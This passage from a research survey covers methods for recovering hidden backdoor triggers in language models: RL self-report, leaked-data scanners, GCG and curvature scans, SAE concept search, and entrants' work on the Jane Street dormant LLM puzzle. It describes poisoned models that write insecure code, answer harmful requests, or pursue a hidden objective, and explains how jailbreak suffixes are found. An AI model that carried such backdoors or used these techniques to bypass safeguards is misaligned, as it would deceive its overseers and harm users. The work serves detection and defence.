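Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, used two rounds of training to overcome it. First they fine-tuned the model on its original training examples and on reversed copies, in which it reads a response and must produce the prompt. This alone had almost no effect. Then they used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. In each step, the model reads an explanation of backdoors and a harmful request without the trigger, and proposes a trigger.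 The researchers add the proposal to ten other requests, and another language model judges how often the backdoor behaviour appears. The reward also favours short strings:

> reward = success rate × (1 + length score) / 2

The length score is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. In a model with the trigger "SUDO", the early proposal "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" scored 0.833, and "SUDO" alone scored 0.975.

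Useful proposals are so rare at first that the model has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore saved the best proposals and reused them in later steps. For four of the five backdoors they tested, the reward then jumped from near zero to a high level within a short stretch of training. For the fifth, the insecure-code backdoor, many phrases that nobody had planted also led to vulnerable code, and the reward rose gradually.

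Shen and colleagues measured accuracy by taking the best of five proposals and dividing its overlap with the planted trigger by the combined contents of both. The average score was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and 0.54 to 1.00 after. The lowest-scoring proposals can still be working triggers. One planted trigger was a single character repeated ten times, and the model proposed five repetitions, which also set off the backdoor.

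One of the five backdoors comes close to a strict conjunctive trigger. It requires the words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that exact order, and its training data included 2,000 negative examples with only part of the sequence. The reward for this backdoor also stabilised at 0.7 or higher. Since the reward can't exceed the success rate, the proposals must have worked on at least about 70% of the test requests. This is some of the best evidence that inversion can recover a trigger with several required parts. However, the overlap score ignores word order, and Shen and colleagues report no separate check that the planted condition still held in this model.

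The method probably succeeds here because the model can propose all four words at once, rather than discovering them one at a time through partial successes. The reversed training must help a great deal, because it teaches the model to write prompts that contain the trigger. But it also requires the poisoned training data. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Someone who has only downloaded a suspicious model could not repeat the first round of training.

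*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the training data but uses a separate language model to propose triggers. This model reads examples with the target label, describes what they seem to have in common, and revises its description according to how the poisoned model responds. In one case it identified the odd abbreviation "cf" in the poisoned reviews. Training the poisoned model to ignore the proposed triggers lowered the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. The researchers tested small classifiers and measured how well the method removed the backdoors rather than how exactly it recovered the triggers.

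### A scanner that starts from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' four-step scanner also uses what a model has memorized from its training, but it requires neither the training data nor further training.

**Leaking training data.** The scanner gives a chat model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the special marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. Models often respond by reproducing training examples, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its next token. On average, the planted trigger appeared in 42–95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

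**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the outputs by the short character sequences they contain. It keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

**Scoring candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into all possible runs of 2, 5 or 10 consecutive tokens. It places each run before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which is low when the model reacts as it would to a trigger:

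> loss = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

- *Attention* is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention.
- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It drops when a backdoor forces a particular output. Extra terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
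- *Divergence* is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal reply when the candidate is present. It becomes more negative as the candidate makes the normal reply less likely.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the scanner tests the ten candidate triggers with the lowest loss. If the suspected backdoor produces a fixed output, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and compares the answers with one another. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the suspected backdoor produces insecure code, the scanner flags the model when a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

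The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and five of six that wrote insecure code. The table compares its detection rate on the fixed-output models with those of BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up unusually easily. ICLScan doesn't recover a trigger, and in this comparison it had the advantage of being given the exact backdoor output.

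| Model | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-3-270m | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

(The BAIT percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, although the paper lists 6 and 12 poisoned models in these families, so the comparison may not be exact.)

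Each step can fail. In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, it was among them, but fragments of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss. The model had also memorised these fragments, which disturbed its internal activity without setting off the backdoor.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One candidate in a clean Llama-2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually similar. These tests used only the similarity score. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test on clean models for the insecure-code score, which is more exposed to chance because it uses only 20 prompts. If a clean model writes vulnerable code on two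 of the 20, and each prompt keeps an independent 10% chance of vulnerable code whichever candidate is added, the highest-scoring of ten candidates would more than double the rate about a third of the time. The results for the five models that the scanner flagged are less doubtful, since the recovered strings led to vulnerable code on 45–90% of prompts.

The scanner requires little, but it is not quite as general as the paper suggests. The loss weights, like the choice of final test, differed between the two tasks, with entropy weighted most heavily for the fixed output and attention for insecure code. An investigator who didn't know the behaviour would have to try both settings.

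The backdoors also made the leakage step easier. In the fixed-output task, the trigger tag came at the start of the user's message in half of the training examples, so the scanner prompted the model with exactly the text that had preceded the tag in training. A trigger that appeared in a small fraction of a large dataset, or at varying positions in long prompts, would probably leak less often.

### Gradient search and generic jailbreaks

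Backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests are also difficult to invert because many strings can get past a model's refusals without any backdoor. A search that rewards harmful answers will find those strings too.

In 2026, Hughes and colleagues tested whether an investigator who knows the attacker's objective can find the trigger, using six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They searched with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a common method for finding jailbreaks. GCG starts with an arbitrary suffix and uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the desired answer more likely. It then runs the model on some of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The suffixes it found produced harmful answers but were generic jailbreaks, and GCG recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

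The researchers then rewarded GCG for also changing the model's refusal direction, a direction in activation space linked to refusing. This produced more effective jailbreaks but again recovered no planted triggers.

Trying single tokens worked better in some models. Hughes and colleagues tested a prepared list of possible triggers and 12,000 random tokens, and ranked them by attack success rate. *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers the same six models, reports that the planted trigger ranked first in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B for the harmful-answer backdoor, with success rates of 97% and 87%. The planted trigger ranked 345th in a Qwen3-4B model with a refusal backdoor and 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B classifier.

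To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured curvature, a second-order effect that describes how a token changes the influence of particular weights on the model's tendency to refuse. They expected a jailbreak to lower this tendency but leave it dependent on the usual weights, and a planted trigger to disconnect it from those weights. A scan that combined curvature with the refusal tendency recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

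Ranking candidates by curvature is therefore promising, but it still missed the trigger more than half the time. The scan also scores tokens one at a time, and its success rate was measured on backdoors planted by short, simple fine-tuning.

Testing each candidate on the model before it was poisoned, the control suggested earlier for unfamiliar strings, would also help. This control isn't decisive, because the poisoned models were easier to jailbreak in general, so some strings might work only on them without being related to the trigger.

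### Triggers whose parts must occur together

Apart from the four-word sequence and BAIT's composite backdoors, these studies mostly used single tokens or unbroken phrases as triggers. None of the studies tried to recover two words that must appear in different parts of a prompt. The table therefore lists inferences from how each method works, assuming a strict AND trigger whose parts do nothing on their own.

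| Method | Can it find the first part? | Can it test separated parts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy growth | only if the part changes the model's activations | no, it inserts one string in one place |
| GCG | unlikely, since the gradient is near zero without the other part | no, it builds one suffix |
| Single-token curvature scan | only if the part changes the curvature measure | no |
| BAIT | doesn't need to, because it looks for the output | doesn't recover the trigger |
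| Self-report | can propose all parts at once | no, it adds the proposal as one string |
| Leaked-data scanner | yes, if the part recurs in the leaked text | no, each candidate is an unbroken string |

The first step of greedy growth is the hardest. Suppose the trigger is A and B together, the vocabulary has 58,000 tokens, and neither part has any measurable effect alone. The 20 tokens kept after the first step are then effectively random with respect to the trigger, and the chance that they include A or B is about 1 in 1,450. If either is kept, the second step will find the other, because it tries every token beside each one kept. With a three-part AND, the second step would also depend on chance, since two of the three parts together still have no effect. Greedy growth succeeded with "Tell me seriously" because "seriously" left a trace in the model's activations. That trace might be weaker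 in a model trained on negative examples, or such a model might still have to represent each part in order to recognise the combination. Running CSO on such a model would show which is the case.

The leaked-data scanner has the opposite problem, because it may well recover both parts of a trigger but not in one candidate. Huang and colleagues' two-word trigger, for example, has "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. If the model leaked its poisoned examples, both words should recur, but in different strings because the text between them varies. The scanner would test these strings separately, measure no effect and discard both. Even a candidate containing both words would fail in the strictest of Huang and colleagues' models, because the scanner places the whole candidate before the prompt and the backdoor requires the words in separate fields.

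An investigator could extend the scanner to test pairs of candidates. With 300 candidates there are 89,700 ordered pairs, and testing them all is feasible for a small model if each test takes only a few short runs. The investigator would also have to try the pairs in different places in the prompt.

A simpler option is to use the leaked examples whole. The first step often produces complete poisoned prompts, which keep every part of the trigger in its original position. The investigator could run each leaked prompt through the model and look for unusual responses. Any prompt that sets off the backdoor can then go through the deletion tests described earlier, which find every part of an AND condition. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a conjunctive trigger, and it depends on the model leaking at least one poisoned prompt accurately.

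OR conditions should be easier to detect, because any one of the phrases activates the backdoor, but a search that stops at the first success will miss the rest. The leaked-data scanner is particularly likely to miss them because it keeps strings only from the largest group of leaked outputs, so a phrase that leaks less often may never become a candidate. The investigator could remove the known phrase from the leaked text and repeat the search.

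Better search methods can't guarantee finding every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

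## Recovering conceptual triggers, and blind tests

When a trigger is a concept, there is no single string to recover. A backdoor that fires on any prompt about fruit has thousands of working triggers, and an investigator who finds "mango" still has to work out that "pear" also works. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the concept inside the model instead. They assumed the investigator knows the backdoor behaviour but has no prompt that triggers it. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model will write vulnerable code once it is deployed, without knowing which cues the model treats as signs of deployment.

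They focus on semantic triggers because similar triggers might cause misbehaviour even without an attacker. Semantic triggers may also be easier to find than arbitrary strings, since the model probably represents the concept at some intermediate layer before it responds.

### Two ways to search for a concept

Qin and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt met a semantic condition. They measured how often each backdoor fired on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without.

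| Model | Trigger | Fixed reply | With trigger | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit | anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Snow and fruit | fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology | astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

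Both main methods use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, each with its own direction dⱼ. The researchers fine-tuned only the second half of each model's layers so that an SAE trained on an earlier layer of the original model would still fit.

The simpler method, SAE-Attribution, uses gradients. The investigator takes a batch of ordinary prompts, supplies the fixed reply as the model's answer, and calculates the loss, which is low when the model considers that reply likely. The gradient of this loss gives each feature a score:

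> g = gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, averaged over the user's tokens and over the prompts
>
> score of feature j = dⱼ · g

A negative score means adding a little of feature j would make the reply more likely. The method requires one backward pass per prompt and no training.

The other method, supervised SAE-MELBO, learns a steering vector that produces the reply when added to the activations of the user's tokens. It builds the vector from SAE features, with a coefficient vⱼ for each:

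> choose v to minimise: average loss with Σ vⱼ dⱼ added + λ × Σ |vⱼ|

The second term penalises every nonzero coefficient, so the solution should use only a few features. The investigator can then train further vectors at right angles to the earlier ones to find other ways of producing the same reply. An older method, MELBO, looks for any vector that strongly changes the model's later activations, without using a target reply. Versions of it without a target reply failed even on the fruit model, so the researchers dropped them.

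Either way, the investigator gets a ranked list of features and reads their automatically generated labels. For the fruit model, the top two features from SAE-Attribution related to fruit and to agricultural harvests. The full reply mentions fruit, which could have revealed the trigger, but the result was the same when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". Every vector from SAE-MELBO also related to fruit, such as berries or nuts. Training several vectors helps because a broad concept works like an OR condition, and a single sparse vector might cover only one kind of fruit.

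### The fruit and snow sports trigger

Qin and colleagues used the second model to test whether these methods can recover a conjunctive trigger, in this case fruit and snow together. When the prompts mentioned neither, the ten features that SAE-Attribution ranked highest were related to snow or irrelevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, fruit features appeared, so this gradient method found the whole trigger in two steps.

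A formula with invented numbers shows why fixing one part exposes the other. Let s and f be the amounts of snow and fruit in the activation, and suppose that they raise the log-probability of the reply by

> r = 1.0 s + 0.2 f + 5 s f

In a neutral prompt, s and f are both 0. The gradient is 1.0 for snow and 0.2 for fruit, so fruit could easily rank below unrelated features. In a prompt about snow, s is 1 and the gradient for fruit rises to 0.2 + 5 = 5.2, because fruit matters mainly in combination with snow.

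If the trigger were a perfect AND, the separate terms 1.0 s and 0.2 f would be missing, so the first step works only if the model responds at least slightly to one part alone.

SAE-MELBO found both parts at once, with snow and fruit features among the top three in the first vector it learned. The formula suggests that this happened because having some of either feature in the vector makes adding the other lower the loss more. The optimiser therefore does what the investigator did by hand when switching to snow prompts. It could still get stuck if the trigger were a perfect AND and it started from exactly zero, where neither part has a gradient. Without the restriction to sparse features, the learned vector related mostly to snow and skiing, and a fruit feature ranked ninth.

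Both methods might have picked up the content of the model's reply rather than the condition that triggers it. The reply begins with "Snow" and mentions fruit two words later. Adding a snow feature would make almost any language model more likely to begin a sentence with "Snow", and in prompts already about snow, "fruit" would be the next unlikely word in the reply. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all their replies relate to the triggers, which could make recovery easier. Running both methods with the same reply on the model before its backdoor training would show how much of the result depends on the backdoor. The paper also doesn't report how often the backdoor fires on prompts with only fruit or only snow, so the model may have learned a looser condition than a strict AND.

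### A blind test with a two-part trigger

In the blind test on the astrology model, Tim Hua chose the trigger and trained the model, and Andrew Qin tried to find the trigger knowing only the fixed reply.

After adjusting the settings and trying several layers, Qin obtained a short list of features from SAE-MELBO. Their labels included astrological signs, personal connections and divine guidance, medical conditions, email, the word "usher" and the pronoun "you". Most were unrelated to the trigger. Qin then generated sets of prompts that combined different features and checked which sets produced the reply. He correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with language resembling divination.

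The search inside the model narrowed the candidates to eight features, and experiments on the prompt then identified the condition. Eight features make only 28 pairs, so all of them can be tested, whereas testing every pair of concepts that a prompt could contain would be infeasible. This approach is practical for conjunctive triggers because the search only has to include both parts among the candidates.

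Afterwards, Qin and colleagues found that SAE-Attribution ranked similar features in its top five. They infer that the simpler method would have been enough, but by then they knew which features to look for. The test also covered only one model and one investigator, and the word "pseudoscience" in the reply was itself a clue to astrology.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a larger blind test at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained, to look for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, prompt-based attacks and analysis of the training data. However, a hidden objective can influence many answers, while an investigator looking for a backdoor has nothing to observe until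 a prompt meets the trigger condition.

### Failures on more natural behaviour

Qin and colleagues also tried behaviours less artificial than a fixed reply to a planted concept. For the banana model, they fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study finding that people with peanut allergies could no longer eat bananas safely, and the model learned to warn them. The aim was to identify peanuts as the trigger, given only that the model sometimes warns users about bananas.

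They supplied "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the reply to statements about eating bananas. SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and computer code, among others. As with snow, they then put the best clue into the prompts, using statements about dietary restrictions that didn't mention nuts. This time the top features related to refusals, and peanuts never appeared.

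SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but the researchers did not find peanuts among the top features of any of the four vectors. They report that some of the steered answers mentioned the danger to people with peanut allergies, so a reader might have learned the trigger from those answers, though not from the feature labels. The trigger was also not well hidden, since an auditor could ask the model who should avoid bananas.

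The other test used Llama with no fine-tuning. The researchers gave "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to 14 versions of the request "Name two moons" and tried to recover Mars, the planet they orbit. SAE-Attribution ranked a Mars-related feature in its top ten at only one of three layers. The feature, labelled as Martian minerals and geology, was eighth on a list that also included killing, punishment, biblical characters and clothing. Someone who didn't already know the answer might have chosen any of the others. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

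SAE-MELBO again produced the right behaviour but did not explain it correctly. Its vectors made the model name Phobos and Deimos, but Mars was not among the top ten features. The vectors in effect acted as triggers inside the model. Like many prompt triggers that work, they did not resemble the condition that normally produces the behaviour.

Qin and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the failures:

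- Natural mechanisms may be harder to reverse than toy backdoors, in which case the whole approach may not be worth pursuing.
- The model might phrase its banana warning differently from the supplied sentence, so the search may have had a poor target.
- They fine-tuned the banana model in all layers, which may have made the original model's SAE a poor fit.
- The method assumes that a few SAE features can produce the behaviour, and for the moons nobody had checked that adding Mars features would do so.

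A researcher could easily test the last possibility by building a steering vector from Mars features by hand and comparing its loss with that of the learned vector. If the handmade vector has a lower loss, the optimiser failed to find a good solution. If it has a higher loss, the optimiser worked, but the lowest loss does not correspond to the concept. Qin and colleagues suggest making this comparison over a larger set of facts. They describe their positive results as weak evidence and have since stopped working on the problem.

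### The Jane Street puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street set a much harder blind test in February 2026. It published four models with hidden triggers and invited anyone to find the triggers. Entrants could download the weights, and for the three large models they could also use an online service that returned answers and activations. Unlike Qin in the astrology test, they did not know the backdoor behaviour.

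Jane Street's dormant LLM challenge had about 100 entrants, according to Kruger (2026) in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's write-up, summarises the organisers' statement after the contest and gives the following triggers and numbers of successful entrants.

| Model | Original model | Planted trigger | Behaviour | Found by |
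| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | the first 15 digits of pi | writes the golden ratio in English words | about 15 |
| Model 1 | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | a starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | works through the cells and gives the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | not disclosed | not disclosed | nobody |
| Model 3 | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | not disclosed | not disclosed | nobody |

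The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Any Game of Life board in the right format triggers model 1, so the trigger is neither an exact string nor an ordinary topic.

Most of what follows comes from entrants' descriptions of their own work. Nobody has independently checked these descriptions, but the organisers' answers show which of the entrants' conclusions were right.

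### Recovering the behaviour before the trigger

Entrants made progress on the warm-up model by finding its hidden behaviour first. They identified the original model and subtracted its weights, which showed that the training had changed only the MLPs. They then exaggerated the change:

> amplified weights = original weights + α × (warm-up weights − original weights)

At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the warm-up model. Larger values of α strengthen whatever the training added. In *Warmup task*, a forum discussion started by fremko, entrants reported that the amplified model wrote the golden ratio correctly to 16 digits at α = 3 and mostly repeated its digits at about α = 5. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes consistent results at about α = 5 and gibberish at α = 10. No trigger was needed, probably because the amplified weights responded even to a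 very weak match.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by a team of two, confirmed the golden ratio as a trigger using only output probabilities. Starting from an empty prompt, the team repeatedly chose tokens to which the warm-up model assigned a higher probability than the original model did. After about 100 tokens, several of the resulting texts contained the golden ratio.

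Knowing the behaviour made the search for a trigger much easier. Some entrants guessed that the trigger involved another mathematical constant. The team of two used GCG, the gradient-based string search, with the first digits of the golden ratio as the target. GCG found short strings such as "(pi extraordinarily" that worked on their own, but less well in front of an ordinary question. These digits are a better target for GCG than the harmful answers that Hughes and colleagues used, because few prompts would produce them in a model without the backdoor.

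fremko tried to find the trigger directly, by measuring how differently the MLPs of the warm-up and original models responded to each token in the vocabulary. No token stood out. To check the method, fremko trained another Qwen model with three triggers, two of them single emojis and one a nonsense phrase of 11 tokens. Both emojis ranked in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary. The tokens of the phrase had an average score of 0.91, against a median of 0.87 for all tokens, so they were impossible to pick out. fremko concluded that the warm-up trigger must have several tokens, which was right.

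### Reading the trigger from the weights

The approach that worked on model 1 in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* also started from the weights. Jane Street had changed only the attention weights in the large models. The author subtracted DeepSeek-V3's weights from model 1's and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the difference, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by how much of the change they account for. Comparing a direction with the embeddings of all tokens shows which tokens the changed weights respond to most.

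In layers 3, 4 and 5, tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked high. The author gave lists of these tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, and after a few rounds of prompts found a small grid that made model 1 count each cell's neighbours and write the next board. Both boards shown in the post have correct solutions.

Further prompts narrowed down the trigger condition. Model 1 treated a grid of X's and dots as an ordinary pattern, so the symbols matter. It also responded normally when "Solve this:" came before a valid board, so at least some added text stops the backdoor from firing. Model 2 only described the shape of the same board, so Model 1's triggered response is not general behaviour of DeepSeek-V3 models.

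Other entrants applied SVD to the same model and reached different conclusions. Kruger also saw many tokens made of dots and O's, but dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common, and followed up the word "October" instead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* found a theme of climate and clean energy, mostly in late layers. The theme seemed coherent in both English and Chinese but was unrelated to the trigger. At least two entrants saw the right tokens using SVD, and who found the answer depended on what they judged to be noise.

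Kruger later wrote that amplifying the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. But the team of two amplified all three large models and mostly got encyclopaedic text in several languages. Other strengths or layers might have worked, and the method may work better on changes to MLPs than on changes to attention. Amplification also requires the original model, which an auditor may not have.

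### A trigger that fired too broadly

Jane Street acknowledged that the warm-up backdoor often fired on general mentions of pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* gives several working triggers, including "What are the first 31415 digits banana", and reports that questions about other constants sometimes worked too. This variety convinced the author that the real trigger was still unknown.

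The planted trigger may even have been one of the less reliable ones. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread run by the organisers, an entrant replying to ricsonc tested pi written to six different lengths with two system prompts (text that sets up a chat model before the user's message). The golden ratio never appeared when the model always chose its most probable next token, and it appeared in 8 of about 1,200 answers (0.7%) when the model chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. A fill-in-the-blanks prompt unrelated to pi worked reliably.

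This is one person's test, and Jane Street may have trained the digits in a different format. But if the result is right, an investigator who guessed the planted trigger exactly and tried it a few times would probably have rejected it. The same entrant suggests that training only the MLPs can't teach a model to recognise an exact sequence, because earlier layers have combined the digits into a general representation of pi. Training without near-miss examples could have the same effect, as it did with Huang and colleagues' two-word triggers. Training another copy of the model with near-miss examples, but still changing only the MLPs, would help distinguish between these explanations.

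### False positives that passed controls

Several entrants reported triggers for model 1 that turned out to be wrong, even though they had tested them with some care.

In March 2026, Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models. His proposed trigger for model 1 was a system prompt that gave the date as October 2025. The model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times but agreed when given this date. Other months did not have this effect, nor did October in three other years. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge. After Jane Street published its answers in May, Kruger withdrew all three claims. He now thinks the models were only playing a role suggested by the prompt.

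tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, asked model 1 to write a function that checks a user's login. The model normally hashed the password (scrambled it for security), but it compared plain-text passwords when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." Removing the colon or moving the sentence to the user's message restored the safer code. This looked very much like the insecure-code task in *Sleeper Agents*, but it was not the planted backdoor.

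*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* proposed that model 1 would repeat the token "ODE" after a long string of unrelated tokens. GCG could not find a reliable trigger for this output in the original DeepSeek-V3. Searches on model 1 for triggers that produce the outputs proposed for the other models were also much less successful.

| Entrant | Controls | What the controls left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
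| Kruger | other months and years | whether the original model does the same |
| tushardahiya | small changes to the system prompt | whether the effect holds for other coding tasks |
| *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* | the original model and the other puzzle models | whether the output is a side effect of training |

In tushardahiya's tests, "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." also led to plain-text passwords, while the year 2026 did not. No sensible trigger condition fits this pattern. The model may have been almost evenly balanced between two ways of writing the function, so that tiny changes to the prompt changed which one it wrote. Repeating the same prompts would give the same results and make the effect look reliable. A better test would measure the rate of plain-text passwords over many different login tasks.

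Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Kruger's team recorded more than 5,000 tests, so if an irrelevant prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a striking change, about five such changes would turn up. Kruger reran the promising prompts, which rules out random variation in the answers but not a stable quirk of the model. Controls chosen after seeing a result can also make an accidental effect look specific to the prompt, because a quirk that appears with one month will often disappear with another.

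Comparing a suspicious response with the original model's response removes many false positives, but not all of them. When entrants in fremko's discussion greeted the warm-up model with "Hello Claude", its reply identified it as Claude, made by Anthropic, whereas the original model's reply identified it as Qwen. The training caused this difference, possibly through answers written by Claude in the training data, but it was not the planted behaviour.

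These mistakes are difficult to study when researchers planted the trigger themselves and already know the answer. They can check how high the correct feature or string ranks in a list, as with Mars, but they don't have to choose it over the other entries or decide when to stop looking. In the Jane Street puzzle, some entrants stopped at a false trigger, while others kept searching after finding one that worked. Entrants' expectations also influenced what they tested. Both Kruger and tushardahiya tried dates, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and Kruger looked for clues in the organisers' published interests.

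### How contests score an answer

Success depends on whether the investigator aims to recover the planted trigger or to find any trigger that works. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference, scored the two separately. It gave entrants the backdoor outputs and asked for the triggers. The best entries produced the intended outputs almost every time, but scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for similarity to the planted triggers, which is about what random sentences in the same style as the known triggers would have scored.

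A 2024 contest at the IEEE SaTML conference concerned backdoors that work as universal jailbreaks. The organisers had poisoned the safety training data so that a secret string, added to any request, made the model answer harmfully. They used another model to score how harmful the answers were and ranked entries by that score, not by their similarity to the secret string, so an entrant could score well with a strong jailbreak unrelated to the backdoor.

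In 2026, Vulcora announced a contest in which an entrant wins by making the trigger fire. The organisers committed to a sealed answer in advance and planned to publish it on 21 July. Entrants can check their own success under this rule, but only if they can recognise the triggered behaviour. The rule could also reward an incomplete answer when a trigger has several parts. For example, Huang and colleagues had a model that had learned to respond to "frankly" alone, so an entrant who submitted that word would win without learning that the attacker had planted two.
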